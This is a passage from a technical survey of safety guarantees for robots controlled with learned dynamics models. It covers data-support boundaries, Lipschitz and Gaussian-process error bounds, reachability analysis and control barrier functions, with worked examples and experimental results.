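Because x̃ₖ is unknown during planning, the planner uses Lipschitz constants of g₀ and g₁ to bound how much the equations can change within a distance ε of xₖ, and from that it bounds the difference between ũₖ and uₖ. It rejects a branch if the equations might have no solution or if the corrected control might exceed the actuators' limits.

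The paper proves two theorems, both on the condition that the three Lipschitz estimates are at least as large as the true constants.

- **Theorem 1.** If the corrected control exists at every step, the real robot is never further than ε from the planned state.
- **Theorem 2.** If the corrected control can also bring the robot back to the plan's final state from anywhere within ε of it, the robot stays within ε + λ of the goal for all time, where λ is the distance from the goal at which the plan may end.

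The proof of Theorem 1 is an induction. If x̃ₖ is within ε of xₖ, the corrected control leads exactly to xₖ₊₁ under the model, and the real robot misses that state by at most ε, so errors do not accumulate. Theorem 2 applies the same step repeatedly to the final state to show that a region around the goal is robustly forward-invariant. To prevent collisions, the planner also checks that every state within ε of the plan is free of obstacles.

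Each of the three constants is an overestimate with probability 0.975. If the samples are independent, all three are overestimates with probability 0.975³, or about 0.927. This probability does not shrink as plans get longer, because it concerns the constants and not the individual runs. Every plan is covered if the constants are right, but if one is too small, every plan made with it may be affected.

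### The corrected control can leave the data

The induction has a gap. It applies the error bound to the executed pair (x̃ₖ, ũₖ), but the bound holds only in D, and the planner has checked only the planned pair (xₖ, uₖ). Its margin of ε covers the difference in state but not the additional difference in control, which can be much larger. In the paper's two-dimensional example, one unit of control moves the state by about 0.2, so correcting a state error of 0.215 requires changing the control by about 1.1, roughly five times the margin. The planner checks the corrected control against the actuators' limits, but not against the training data.

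A trolley on a rail shows how the theorem can fail. Its learned model is g(x, u) = x + 0.1u, and its motor accepts commands from −5 to 5. The recordings cover every position, but only with commands between −0.2 and 0.2. With balls of radius 0.3, D includes commands from −0.5 to 0.5. The rail's slight slope, which the model omits, adds 0.1 to every real step. The error is therefore the same throughout D, so L = 0 and ε = 0.1.

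The plan is to stand still at position 0 with u = 0, and it passes all the checks. After one step the real trolley is at 0.1, so the controller commands −1 to bring it back. That command is twice as strong as any in D. If the motor's electronics ignore commands stronger than 0.8, the trolley drifts to 0.2 and then 0.3 while the controller commands −2 and −3, even though Theorem 1 guarantees that the trolley stays within 0.1 of the plan.

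The theorem also needs (x̃ₖ, ũₖ) to lie in D, a condition that Knuth and colleagues do not state. This condition is easy to meet when the data cover every permitted control at every recorded state, as on the cambered road. Their two-dimensional experiment comes close to this coverage because its training controls are spread over the whole permitted range. The data for their robot arm consist of expert motions and small variations on them, so a corrected control could more easily leave D. Theorem 2 needs the same condition for the controls that hold the robot at the goal.

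A successor by three of the same researchers closes the gap. Chou, Ozay and Berenson (2021), in *Model Error Propagation via Learned Contraction Metrics for Safe Feedback Motion Planning*, point out that strong feedback can take the control far from those the model was trained on. Their planner accepts a planned pair only if it lies within

r − s − v

of a training pair, where s bounds the tracking error and v bounds the feedback correction. For the trolley this distance is 0.3 − 0.1 − 1, which is negative, so the planner would refuse the plan. They do not present the stricter test as a repair of the earlier proof.

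### Experiments with LMTD-RRT

Knuth and colleagues tested the planner in simulation on three systems: an artificial two-dimensional one, a quadrotor with six states and six controls, and a Kuka arm with seven joints. They compared the planner with an RRT that uses a learned model but ignores D. A run's tracking error is the largest distance between the real and planned states.

| System | ε | Runs | Worst tracking error | Mean tracking error when ignoring D |
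|---|---|---|---|---|
| Two-dimensional | 0.215 | 70 | 0.199 | 8.746 |
| Quadrotor | 0.134 | 100 | 0.011 | 10.59 |
| Arm, no obstacles | 0.111 | 25 | 0.038 | 0.090 |
| Arm, with obstacles | 0.111 | 20 | 0.107 | not reported |

No run exceeded its bound, despite the gap in the proof. The bound was nearly tight for the two-dimensional system and for the arm among obstacles, but more than ten times too large for the quadrotor.

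Feedback was essential in the two-dimensional system. Without it, the mean tracking error for LMTD-RRT's plans rose to 12.84, higher than for the planner that ignored D. The plans stayed in the domain, but the uncorrected robot could drift out of it and diverge. Feedback does not provide this protection outside the domain. For the quadrotor, correcting plans that ignored D tended to increase the error, because the corrections relied on a model that was wrong there.

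The researchers also ran the quadrotor planner on an obstacle course with 500 random seeds, and none of the flights collided. All 500 flights used the same model and the same estimated constants, so they provide little evidence about the figure of 0.927, which is how often the estimation procedure gets all three constants right.

The guarantee for the arm is weaker than the one in the theorems. The arm's collision checker tested random configurations near each planned state and could have missed an obstacle, as the paper acknowledges. The first arm experiment also estimated L from only 275 extra points in a 14-dimensional space. The estimate requires independent samples, and neighbouring points on a recorded motion are not independent.

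The method requires the real dynamics to be deterministic, because two recordings of the same state and control with different outcomes would give an infinite slope. It also requires the robot to have as many controls as states, which excludes an ordinary car.

### Systems with fewer controls

A car modelled by its position, heading and speed has four state variables but only two controls, turning rate and acceleration. If the car is half a metre too far left, no single command can put it back on its path, so it has to steer towards the path over several steps and then straighten out. Chou and colleagues replace the one-step correction with a controller that removes errors gradually.

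They use *contraction theory*, which studies systems whose trajectories approach one another. With a contracting controller and a perfect model, the distance between the real and planned trajectories shrinks exponentially at a rate λ. A *contraction metric*, which neural networks can learn from data, defines how to measure that distance at each state. Model error pushes the robot away from the plan and the controller pulls it back, so the robot stays in a tube around the plan.

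The width of the tube feeds back into the error. A robot further from its plan may be further from the data and may need stronger corrections, both of which allow a larger model error. In the simplest case, where the metric is ordinary distance and the correction is at most δ times the tracking error s, the bound grows or shrinks according to

ds/dt ≤ −(λ − L(1 + δ)) s + L d + eᵢ,

where d is the distance from the planned pair to a training pair and eᵢ is the model's error at that training pair. The controller wins if λ exceeds L(1 + δ). A more general metric multiplies the L in the bracket by a factor that depends on how unevenly the metric stretches space.

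This factor is large, about 7.3, with the constants that Chou and colleagues report for their quadrotor, and the bracket is about −0.06. The guaranteed tube therefore keeps widening along the plan, and a long enough plan will fail the test r − s − v. The paper proves that the robot stays in D and reaches the neighbourhood of the goal, but it has no counterpart to Theorem 2 showing that the robot remains there.

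The resulting planner, LMTCD-RRT, computes the tube along each branch and rejects the branch if the tube hits an obstacle or fails the test for D. Because the error bound depends on the nearby training data, the tube stays narrower where the model is accurate, which steers the planner towards those regions. The method now needs more estimates. The car and the quadrotor each need five, including one to check that the controller contracts throughout D. Each estimate holds with probability 0.975, so the probability that all five hold is about 0.88.

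Chou and colleagues compared LMTCD-RRT with four simpler planners on a simulated car, a planar quadrotor with six states and two controls, and a rope with 22 states and two controls. The rope task was to pull one end until the other reached a target, without the rope touching an obstacle. The model learned from three demonstrations and random variations on them. The table shows the number of trials in which the real system left its computed tube.

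| Planner | Car (50 trials) | Quadrotor (65) | Rope (10) |
|---|---|---|---|
| LMTCD-RRT | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Stays in D, assumes the average training error | 6 | 14 | 10 |
| Stays in D, assumes the largest training error | 0, but no plan in 19 | no plan in any | 6 |
| May leave D, assumes the largest training error | 48 | 32 | 10 |
| May leave D, uses LMTCD-RRT's error bound | 43 | 65 | 9 |

The last row is the best evidence for treating the edge of the data as an obstacle. That planner used the same error formula as LMTCD-RRT, except that it could leave D, and its tubes were wrong in 117 of 125 trials because the estimate of L came from samples inside D and was too small outside. Staying in D was not sufficient by itself. Assuming the largest training error everywhere blocked many plans for the car and all plans for the quadrotor. It still underestimated the error for the rope, because the error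 between training pairs can exceed the error at any of them.

Planning was slow, averaging six minutes for the car, one for the quadrotor and nine for the rope. Shen and Chou cite both methods as examples of slow offline verification, which is part of their case for a faster tool.

### Noise, cameras and excursions from the data

Both methods require deterministic dynamics, which prevented their use on hardware because real robots do not respond identically to identical commands. Knuth, Chou and colleagues (2022) remove this requirement in *Statistical Safety and Robustness Guarantees for Feedback Motion Planning*. They train a second network to predict how far the real motion may differ from the model's prediction, then use extreme value theory to estimate how much larger than predicted that difference can be. The calculation no longer uses the slope of the error between noisy recordings.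 The guarantee depends on five estimates, each with confidence 0.99, which gives a joint confidence of about 0.95.

Their planner checks states and controls separately, each with its own margin, so corrected controls stay inside the trusted domain here too. For the small quadrotor they flew, they also thinned the recorded flight data to get roughly independent samples.

In one of the physical tests, a wheeled Jackal robot completed 24 runs among barrels without a collision. When the planner checked the planned path for obstacles but not the tube around it, 6 of 15 runs hit a barrel. The 2021 method could not plan for either physical robot because its estimate of L was infinite.

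*Safe Output Feedback Motion Planning from Images via Learned Perception Modules* (Chou, Ozay and Berenson, 2022) extends the trusted domain to robots that estimate their state from camera images. Its error bound applies to the learned perception system and holds with high probability near the training data.

Srinivasan, Leeman and Chou (2026) object in *Safety Beyond the Training Data* that trusted domains require dense data, whereas robots with little data often have to leave the region it covers for a while. They let the robot cross unsupported regions and widen the predicted sets there using a weighted form of conformal prediction. The guarantee still assumes a limit on how quickly the distribution of model errors changes with distance from the recorded pairs.

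In one of their simulations, a car had to cross a strip with no training data and avoid an obstacle. The method succeeded in all ten runs, while a planner that ignored model error failed in two. With a 12-state quadcopter, the method succeeded in eight of ten runs and the other planner in four. One of the method's two failures was numerical and caused no collision. The researchers take the other as a sign that the predicted sets may need to widen faster. In another test, the car drove outside its training data. The real errors at first fell outside the predicted sets and came back inside only as the car collected new measurements.

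## Gaussian-process models: an error bound that grows instead of a boundary

Srinivasan and colleagues let a robot leave its data for a while by widening the predicted sets. An older line of work applies this idea everywhere, with no boundary around the data. The model gives an error bound for every state-control pair, small near the recordings and larger away from them, and the safety proof uses this bound in place of the single number ε. The robot may enter a poorly known region if it can tolerate the error there, but usually it can't, so these regions fail the safety test without anyone having to label them unsafe.

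### Predictions with error bars

Most of this work uses a *Gaussian process*, which is a probability distribution over functions. The engineer first chooses a *kernel* k(z, z′), which sets how strongly the function's values at two state-control pairs z and z′ are correlated. With the most common kernels, the correlation fades as the pairs get farther apart, at a rate set by a *length scale*. The recordings then make some functions more probable and others less. The resulting distribution of the function's value at each pair z is a bell curve with a mean μ(z), which serves as the prediction, and a standard deviation σ(z).

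Both have exact formulas. Let K be the table of kernel values between recorded pairs, c(z) the list of kernel values between z and each recorded pair, y the recorded outcomes and s the standard deviation of the measurement noise. If the prior guess is zero, then

μ(z) = c(z)ᵀ (K + s²I)⁻¹ y,

σ²(z) = k(z, z) − c(z)ᵀ (K + s²I)⁻¹ c(z).

With a single noise-free recording and the usual bell-shaped kernel, σ is zero at the recording. It rises to 47% of its prior value half a length scale away, 80% at one length scale and 99% at two. Beyond that it levels off, and the prediction returns to the prior guess.

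The outcomes y appear only in the formula for the mean. Once the kernel is fixed, σ depends on where the recordings lie and not on what they showed, so it measures support and not accuracy. Turning it into an error bound takes further premises. The bound has the form

‖f(z) − μ(z)‖ ≤ β σ(z) for every pair z, with probability at least 1 − δ.

Berkenkamp, Turchetta and colleagues (2017), in *Safe Model-based Reinforcement Learning with Stability Guarantees*, start from a rough physical model and learn only its error. They assume that this error belongs to the kernel's *reproducing kernel Hilbert space*, a family of functions built from copies of the kernel, and that its norm there is at most B. Roughly, the norm is high for functions that are large or change faster than the kernel leads one to expect. They also assume that large measurement errors are about as rare as under a bell curve. The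 bound then holds with

β = B + 4s √(γ + 1 + ln(1/δ)),

where γ is the most that the given number of recordings could reveal about the function. Other researchers assume instead that f is a random draw from the Gaussian process. Data cannot confirm either premise, since two functions can agree at every recording and still have very different norms.

With β = 2, the interval contains the true value at any one state with about 95% probability. A certificate for a whole region needs a larger β, because the interval must contain the true value at all of the region's states at once.

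### Going downhill on a grid

Berkenkamp and colleagues certify a *region of attraction*, a forward-invariant set from which every run converges to the goal. They use a *Lyapunov function* v, which is zero at the goal and positive elsewhere, like height above the bottom of a bowl. A mechanical system's energy is a good candidate. If every step from the set {x : v(x) ≤ c} lowers v, then that set is a region of attraction.

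With a learned model, the next value of v is uncertain. If v changes by at most L_v per unit of distance, its worst case is

U(x) = v(μ(x, π(x))) + L_v β σ(x, π(x)).

No computer can check this at infinitely many states, so the method checks a grid in which every state lies within a distance τ of some grid point. Each grid point with v(x) ≤ c must satisfy

U(x) < v(x) − L_Δ τ, where L_Δ = L_v L_f (L_π + 1) + L_v.

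The allowance L_Δ τ covers the states between grid points. L_f and L_π are Lipschitz constants of the dynamics and the policy. Suppose v is 1.00 at a grid point, the model predicts 0.90 for the next step, the uncertainty term is 0.05 and the allowance is 0.03. The point passes because the worst case, 0.90 + 0.05 = 0.95, is less than 1.00 − 0.03 = 0.97. If σ were twice as large, the worst case would be 1.00 and the point would fail. The certified region is the largest set {v ≤ c} in which every grid point passes, so it stops growing where the model becomes too uncertain.

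Very close to the goal, v is smaller than the allowance, so no point can pass. There the method assumes that a known initial policy already stabilises a small region.

The system may experiment with control u in state x only if, in the same worst case, the next value of v is at most c. It then lands back in the certified region, where the policy can return it to the goal. Among the permitted pairs, it tries the one with the widest interval. New data shrink the intervals, which lets the region grow and permits more experiments. Berkenkamp and colleagues prove that, with probability at least 1 − δ, no experiment leaves the true region of attraction. An idealised version of the algorithm is also guaranteed to explore as much as possible, up to a chosen accuracy, but their practical version is not.

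They tested the practical version on a simulated inverted pendulum whose motor is too weak to recover beyond a certain angle. The prior model had too low a mass and no friction. After 50 data points, the certified region of a neural-network policy had grown well beyond the initial one and still lay inside the true region. The pendulum never fell during learning.

However, the theorem does not cover this experiment, because Berkenkamp and colleagues found the theoretical intervals too conservative and set β to 2. With that value, the intervals hold with high probability at each state separately, but not over the whole region.

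### A quadrotor that retreats when its model fails

Fisac, Akametalu and colleagues (2017), in *A General Safety Framework for Learning-Based Control in Uncertain Robotic Systems*, used similar intervals on real quadrotors. They represented everything their physical model missed as a state-dependent disturbance d(x). They fitted a Gaussian process to this disturbance using the differences between measured and predicted accelerations. At each state, their safety analysis allowed for every disturbance in the 95% interval, from μ(x) − 1.96σ(x) to μ(x) + 1.96σ(x).

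The analysis, *Hamilton–Jacobi reachability*, treats safety as a game in which one player chooses controls to avoid a crash and the other chooses disturbances from the intervals to cause one. The value V(x) is the smallest margin to the obstacles over the whole future when both play perfectly, and it is negative if a crash is unavoidable. The *safe set* is the set of states with V(x) ≥ 0. Wider intervals give the second player more options and lower V, so states where the dynamics are poorly known tend to fall outside the safe set. The quadrotor may use any control inside the safe set, but at the edge a filter applies the safest control.

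Fisac and colleagues also prove that every smaller set {V ≥ α} with α ≥ 0 is invariant, and that the intervals have to be correct only on the set's surface, because a continuous path cannot leave the set without crossing that surface. The intervals therefore need to be correct on only one such surface between the quadrotor and the ground. If measurements give reason to doubt the model, the quadrotor can retreat to a set with a higher α.

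The filter keeps updating the probability that the disturbance at the current state lies in the interval used for the proof. If this probability falls below a threshold, the safe control takes over. This check covers only the current state. Checking a whole surface requires a joint probability over many points, and the numerical methods of the time could handle only about 25.

In one test, a quadrotor had to follow a path between the floor and a ceiling at 2.8 metres. It began with a cautious bound of 1.5 m/s² on the disturbance everywhere. After ten seconds of flight, the Gaussian process produced narrower, nominally 95% intervals and a larger safe set, but the intervals were overconfident and the safe set too permissive. Measured disturbances soon came close to the limits of these intervals, and the filter repeatedly stopped the quadrotor from descending. A new analysis with twenty seconds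 of data gave a safe set between the first two in size, and the filter no longer intervened for lack of confidence.

In another test, the researchers switched on a fan near the floor during the flight. The quadrotor hit the ground repeatedly without the confidence check, but stayed away from the disturbed air with it. As in Cao and Bansal's slippery zone, conditions had changed since the model was made, and σ could not reflect this. Instead, the new measurements shifted the mean. It helped that the fan's effect increased gradually towards the floor, because the quadrotor could detect the disturbed air only by entering it.

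### Work of 2025 and 2026

Fisac and colleagues need a physical model to start from, and their disturbance cannot depend on the control. Oh, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *Gaussian Process Data-Driven Hamiltonian for Probabilistic Safe Set Construction*, remove both restrictions and treat reach-avoid problems as well. In Hamilton–Jacobi analysis, the dynamics matter only through the fastest rate at which some control can raise V. If p is the gradient of V and Σ the covariance of the Gaussian process, they replace this rate with the cautious estimate

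max over u of { pᵀμ(x, u) − β √(pᵀΣ(x, u)p) }.

Only uncertainty in the direction p matters, so an error that pushes the system neither towards danger nor away from it does not affect the computed set. If the dynamics are a draw from the assumed Gaussian process, the computed set lies inside the true safe set with a chosen probability.

They offer two ways of choosing β, one that covers every state and control and one that covers only the grid on which the computer solves the problem. The table gives the results for a system with two state variables, one control and 100 noise-free observations.

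| Allowed probability of failure | β for all states | True safe set recovered | β for the grid | True safe set recovered |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 5.48 | 69.8% | 4.26 | 78.8% |
| 0.1 | 6.45 | 63.0% | 4.73 | 74.6% |
| 0.01 | 7.33 | 54.5% | 5.32 | 70.9% |
| 0.001 | 8.02 | 48.7% | 5.63 | 68.3% |

Covering a single state with 95% probability would take a β of only about 2.45 here. The difference shows how much smaller β could be in the earlier experiments, whose intervals hold for only one state at a time. Even with the larger β, the method recovered more of the true safe set than an earlier method based on a single Lipschitz constant, although Oh and colleagues gave that method a constant computed from the true dynamics.

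Exact Gaussian-process regression takes time proportional to the cube of the number of recordings, so twice the data takes eight times as long. Faster approximations have existed for years, but according to Jagdt, Menn and colleagues (2026), in *Scalable Gaussian Process Regression via Deterministic Trigonometric Features*, none had an error bound that holds at all states at once. They approximate the kernel with a fixed set of sine and cosine waves and add a term to the bound for whatever the waves cannot represent. A predictive controller using their model explored about as well as one using an exact Gaussian process, and needed less computation on large data sets.

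*A robust and adaptive MPC formulation for Gaussian process models* (2025) plans one nominal trajectory and uses the local error bounds to scale a reachable set around it, which avoids a grid over the state space. It also accounts for the fact that these bounds are not nested. After new data arrive, the interval at a state can shift partly outside the old one, so a plan that passed before may now fail. Berkenkamp and colleagues handle the same problem by keeping only the overlap of all intervals so far.

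*Sampling-Based Safe Reinforcement Learning* (2026) draws many possible dynamics from the Gaussian process and enforces the safety constraints on all of them. Its proof can require a very large number of draws, though far fewer gave safe policies in practice. In *Safe and Near-Optimal Control with Online Dynamics Learning* (2025), every safety claim depends on one bound that holds with probability 1 − δ. *Safe Reinforcement Learning via Recovery-based Shielding with Gaussian Process Dynamics Models* (2026) relies on a norm limit like Berkenkamp and colleagues' limit. If such a limit is wrong, all the guarantees that depend on it may fail together.

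### Graded bound or hard boundary

The cambered road shows what a graded bound gains. Suppose the recordings reach only 0.8 metres from the centre line. A hard boundary then limits the certified strip to 0.8 metres on each side. Suppose a graded bound stays at 0.05 up to that point and grows by 0.1 for each metre beyond it. The robot can hold its position at an offset c beyond 0.8 if

0.2c + 0.05 + 0.1(c − 0.8) ≤ 0.3,

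which gives c ≤ 1.1. The robot gains 30 centimetres on each side without any new recordings, and nobody has to choose a threshold for "too uncertain".

The gain depends on how fast the error is assumed to grow. If the error actually grows by 0.5 per metre, it reaches 0.2 at an offset of 1.1 metres, and a robot there can slide out to 1.22 metres under full steering. The certificate for the 0.8-metre strip remains valid because it does not depend on any assumption about the road beyond the strip.

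In a Gaussian process, the kernel determines how the error bound grows away from the training data. Schoellig and colleagues show the risk of poor kernel settings using a car on hilly ground, where the recorded data have a gap. Well-tuned settings gave wide error bars in the gap, while wrong settings gave biased predictions and error bars that were too narrow.

Because σ levels off away from the data, even an unexplored region can pass the test if the controller can overcome an error of β times σ's maximum value. The test is sound if the prior is right, but engineers usually fit the kernel's settings to the recordings, which contain no information about a patch of gravel that nobody has driven on. Chou and colleagues' Lipschitz bound, which also grows with distance from the data, failed in a similar way when a planner could leave the data.

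The case for a boundary is stronger for neural networks, because they usually have no comparable formula for the error outside the data. Schoellig and colleagues note that reliable uncertainty estimates for such flexible models remain difficult to obtain. Frauenknecht and colleagues choose neural ensembles because Gaussian processes scale poorly with large data sets. They assume accurate predictions only inside the data support and have no error bound outside it to use in a proof. Drawing a boundary requires less, because the ensemble's disagreement only has to separate pairs where the model is accurate from those where it is not.

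The pendulum, the quadrotor model and Oh and colleagues' example also have only two state variables each, whereas Chou and colleagues planned for a rope with 22. Part of this gap comes from the grids used in the Lyapunov and Hamilton–Jacobi computations rather than from the Gaussian process. Like those in hybridization, these grids scale poorly with the number of state variables.

A graded bound therefore suits a small system with a good physical model and a modest amount of data. An engineer could also combine the two approaches by using the Gaussian process's error bound where σ is small and rejecting every pair where σ is close to its maximum. The certificate would then not depend on the prior where the data provide almost no information.

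## Barrier functions that are negative at the edge of the data

Berkenkamp and colleagues and Fisac and colleagues both describe a safe region with a function of the state, and prove that the system cannot cross one of the function's level surfaces. The same kind of proof works for a boundary around the data. Engineers look for a function that is positive well inside the region the data covers and negative at its edge, and whose value can always be kept from falling below zero by some control. A system that starts where the function is positive then never leaves the region the data covers.

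### A function that stays above zero

Most of this work uses continuous time, in which f gives the rate of change of the state, ẋ = f(x, u), instead of the next state. A *control barrier function* is a smooth function h of the state for which some permitted control always satisfies

∇h(x) · f(x, u) ≥ −κ h(x),

where κ is a positive constant. The left side is the rate at which h changes as the system moves. The certified set is C = { x : h(x) ≥ 0 }, and the inequality must hold on an open region that contains C. Robey, Hu and colleagues (2020), in *Learning Control Barrier Functions from Expert Demonstrations*, use a more general definition, with any increasing function of h that is zero at zero in place of κh.

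Deep inside C, where h is large, the inequality lets h fall quickly. At the edge, where h is zero, it may not fall at all. If the controller satisfies the inequality at every moment, the quantity e^{κt} h(x(t)) never decreases, because its rate of change is e^{κt} times ∇h · f + κh, which is not negative. Therefore

h(x(t)) ≥ e^{−κt} h(x(0)) ≥ 0

for every run that starts in C, which makes C forward-invariant. Lindemann, Hu and colleagues (2020), in *Learning Hybrid Control Barrier Functions from Data*, prove the general version in much the same way, by comparing h with a quantity that decays as fast as the inequality allows.

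In discrete time, the matching condition is h(next x) ≥ γ h(x) for some γ between 0 and 1. The cambered road has a simple example, h(x) = 1.25 − |x|. Under the policy u = −0.24x, the worst error makes the next offset 0.96|x| + 0.05, so

h(next x) ≥ 1.2 − 0.96|x| = 0.96 h(x).

The function is zero at 1.25 metres and −0.75 at the edge of the data.

A barrier function also gives a safety filter. At each moment, the filter changes another policy's proposed control only as much as needed to satisfy the inequality. For control-affine dynamics, the inequality is linear in u, so this is a small optimisation problem that a computer can solve while the robot moves.

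### Sampling a layer around the recordings

Robey and colleagues assume that the equations of motion are known exactly. Their data are recordings of an expert keeping the system safe, which show that a safe control exists at each recorded state. The recordings also define the region D in which the barrier function has to be checked, which is the union of balls of radius r around the recorded states. They choose r, or leave out recordings, so that D contains no obstacle.

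Safe demonstrations contain no examples of where h should be negative, so a function fitted to them alone could be positive everywhere. Robey and colleagues therefore surround D with a thin layer and sample points from it by computer. Nobody has to drive the system there, and the sampled points need no controls. Among the functions that satisfy the following constraints, they look for the one with the smallest norm:

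- h(xᵢ) ≥ γ₁ at the recorded states well inside D.
- h(xⱼ) ≤ −γ₂ at every sampled point in the layer.
- ∇h(xᵢ) · f(xᵢ, uᵢ) + κh(xᵢ) ≥ γ₃ at every recorded pair.

The positive margins γ₁, γ₂ and γ₃ extend the constraints from the samples to the states between them. Let L_h be a Lipschitz constant of h, and suppose that every point x in the layer is within a distance s of some sample xⱼ. Then

h(x) ≤ h(xⱼ) + L_h s ≤ −γ₂ + L_h s,

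which is negative if s < γ₂/L_h. The same argument shows that h is not negative in the balls around the inner recordings if r ≤ γ₁/L_h. For the derivative condition, let L_q limit how fast the left side of the third constraint can change with the state while the control stays fixed. If r ≤ γ₃/L_q, the control from the nearest recording satisfies the condition at every state in D.

Together these conditions ensure that C lies inside D and that some control keeps the system in C. The values of h beyond the layer don't matter, because a continuous path must cross the layer first.

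The constraints can conflict, because h must drop from γ₁ at the last recording to −γ₂ at the layer with a slope of at most L_h. Robey and colleagues therefore require h to be positive only at recordings that are at least (γ₁ + γ₂)/L_h from the layer's samples. As a result, the outer rim of the recorded region may be left uncertified.

In their two-dimensional example, D is a ring with radii of about 0.133 and 0.467, and the certified set is a ring from about 0.233 to 0.4, with just over half the area of D. The margins were 0.1, 0.3 and 0.01, with r = 0.0167 and s = 0.0333. By the conditions above, h could change by at most 6 per unit of distance near the inner recordings and by less than 9 in the layer, and L_q could be at most 0.6. The researchers checked these limits using the size of the gradient at each sample. For such small balls, it should be close to the true Lipschitz constant,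 but it is not a strict bound because the function may be steeper between samples.

The number of samples needed to cover a region this densely grows exponentially with the number of state variables. Robey and colleagues reply that demonstrations confine the problem to the part of the space that matters. They also advise experts to demonstrate moving away from danger, because such recordings satisfy the derivative condition by a larger margin.

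The hole in the ring contains no obstacle, yet the layer makes h negative along the ring's inner edge too. A variant drops the samples along that edge if every path from the hole to an obstacle passes through C. The argument for dropping them relies on the path being continuous and on the dynamics in C, so it should hold even if the dynamics in the hole are unknown.

### Jumps and model errors

Lindemann and colleagues also assume known dynamics, but they allow the state to jump, as a walking robot's velocity does when a foot hits the ground. They add the constraint that some control makes h nonnegative after each jump, again with a margin at the recorded pairs. In one test, the speed of a simulated bouncing ball had to stay at or below 2. They trained a neural network on 5,000 safe states and 4,560 samples in the layer, and it kept the ball in the certified set throughout the 2.25-second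 simulation.

A jump can cross the layer of negative values at the edge of the data and land where training does not constrain h. If h happens to be positive there, the jump passes the test h ≥ 0 even though the system has left the data. Recorded jumps normally land among other recordings, but the training constraints on these jumps do not require this, so a user should check the landing points separately.

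Robey, Lindemann and colleagues (2021), in *Learning Robust Hybrid Control Barrier Functions for Uncertain Systems*, no longer need exact equations. They assume an estimated model g and a bound Δ(x, u) on its error, and they strengthen the derivative condition to

∇h(x) · g(x, u) − ‖∇h(x)‖ Δ(x, u) ≥ −κ h(x).

The model error can lower the rate of change of h by at most ‖∇h‖Δ, so the real rate is at least the left side, and the invariance proof applies to the real system. For jumps, the subtracted term is the error bound times a Lipschitz constant of h.

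The bound Δ is an assumption. In a test with a simulated walking robot whose hip mass was uncertain, the researchers set Δ to 0.1 and noted that they could have determined it more accurately. In another test, with random disturbances added to the robot's motion, the robust barrier let the robot take more steps on average than the version without Δ, which did better than the controller that had supplied the demonstrations. Training left out the Lipschitz constraints, so someone has to check them afterwards.

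With learned dynamics, the filter could fail as the trolley's controller did, by choosing a control that appears in no recording and for which the error bound may not hold. The remedy is to let the filter choose only controls that form a supported pair with the current state. Such a control always exists in D, because the proof relies on the control from the nearest recording.

Lindemann, Robey and colleagues (2021), in *Learning Robust Output Control Barrier Functions from Safe Expert Demonstrations*, extend the approach to controllers that receive only measurements. They assume models of the dynamics and the measurements, each with an error bound, and test the method on camera images in a driving simulator.

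### In-Distribution Barrier Functions

In *In-Distribution Barrier Functions*, Castañeda, Nishimura and colleagues (2023) start with only camera images and controls from safe demonstrations, without equations or a list of state variables. They object that the earlier methods need a nominal model, cannot handle images, and find the boundary of the data in a way that does not scale to large data sets.

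Their method trains one network to compress each image into a latent state and another to predict how that state changes. A third network represents the barrier function h. Its training loss sums penalties for violating the same three constraints, using the learned dynamics in place of the known ones.

In latent space it is hard to say where a layer just outside the data would lie. Castañeda and colleagues find it through unusual actions:

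1. They train a network to imitate the demonstrator, so that it gives a probability density over controls for each state.
2. At each recorded state they draw random controls and keep those whose density is below a threshold.
3. They apply each of these controls for one step in the learned dynamics and treat the resulting state as unsafe.

Predicting only one step ahead keeps the artificial unsafe states close to the data, where they are most useful for placing the boundary. However, the labels depend on the model's predictions for controls that are rare in the demonstrations, where the model is least reliable. An unusual control can also lead to a familiar state, for example by moving the system from one recorded path to another nearby. Training then lowers h at a state where it should be positive.

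Training with this method does not guarantee invariance. Some penalties may remain above zero, and even if they all vanish, the constraints are guaranteed only at the samples. The method has no density or Lipschitz condition to extend them beyond the samples, and no error bound for the learned dynamics. Castañeda and colleagues therefore call h "CBF-like" (like a control barrier function) and say it encourages the system to stay in the data. In two simulated tasks, one with an overhead camera and one with a camera on the vehicle, the filter kept the system much closer to the demonstrations and made it safer.

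### Certifying part of a trained barrier

A trained function can still be a good starting point for a proof. In *Extracting Forward Invariant Sets from Neural Network-Based Control Barrier Functions*, Vaisi, Ferlez and Shoukry (2025) start with a discrete-time neural-network model of the closed loop and a trained barrier network. Within a fixed region, they find a subset that the model provably never leaves. Both networks use *ReLU* units, which output their input if it is positive and zero otherwise, and the barrier network has only one hidden layer. The description here reverses their sign convention for the barrier.

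The algorithm first finds where the barrier condition holds. It takes a box of states and computes a lower bound on h after one step of the model. If the bound is not negative, it keeps the box. Otherwise it splits the box and checks the pieces the same way, until they are too small to split further.

The algorithm then traces the set where h ≥ 0. Each hidden unit switches on or off along a flat surface, a *hyperplane*, and these surfaces cut the state space into pieces on which h is linear. Starting from a point where h is positive, the algorithm moves to a neighbouring piece wherever the positive region continues across the shared face. This gives one *connected component*, meaning all the points that can be reached from the starting point without leaving the set. The component must lie within the boxes that passed.

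A trained h may have several such components, and in discrete time the system can jump from one to another. Suppose h is positive on the cambered road between −1.25 and 1.25 metres and also, by accident, between 1.4 and 1.6. A robot at 1.25 that does not steer moves to 1.5 under the model. The test h(next x) ≥ 0 passes, although the robot has left the first interval and will be at 1.8, outside both intervals, a step later.

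Vaisi and colleagues therefore require h to be negative at every state outside the chosen component that the system could reach from it in one step. They use a Lipschitz constant of the dynamics to compute a region that contains every possible next state, then check that h is negative everywhere in that region outside the component. This negative layer is wider than any single step, so the system cannot jump over it.

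The pendulum test used an estimate of 0.8 for this constant, which looks too low. A pendulum's angle hardly changes in a hundredth of a second, so two states that differ only in angle stay about the same distance apart. An accurate model should therefore have a constant of about 1 or more. The formula for the region has enough slack to cover a constant of 1.8, so the low estimate probably did no harm.

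### Building the barrier to fit the model

Samanipour and Poonawala (2024), in *Invariant Set Estimation for Piecewise Affine Dynamical Systems*, skip the trained barrier and construct one directly. A ReLU network divides its region into cells and is *affine* on each, meaning linear plus a constant. They work in continuous time and give the barrier the same structure:

ẋ = Aᵢx + aᵢ and h(x) = pᵢ · x + qᵢ in cell i.

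Because both are affine, the barrier condition holds throughout a cell if it holds at the cell's corners. The search therefore becomes a *linear program*, an optimisation problem with linear constraints that computers can solve efficiently. The constraints require the barrier condition to hold at every corner, h to have equal values where cells meet, and h to be negative at the corners on the region's outer boundary. The objective is chosen to make h positive at as many interior corners as possible.

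If no such function exists for the current cells, the program reports which boundary constraints failed. The algorithm then splits the affected cells and tries again, with a limit of one hour. A successful result needs no separate verification.

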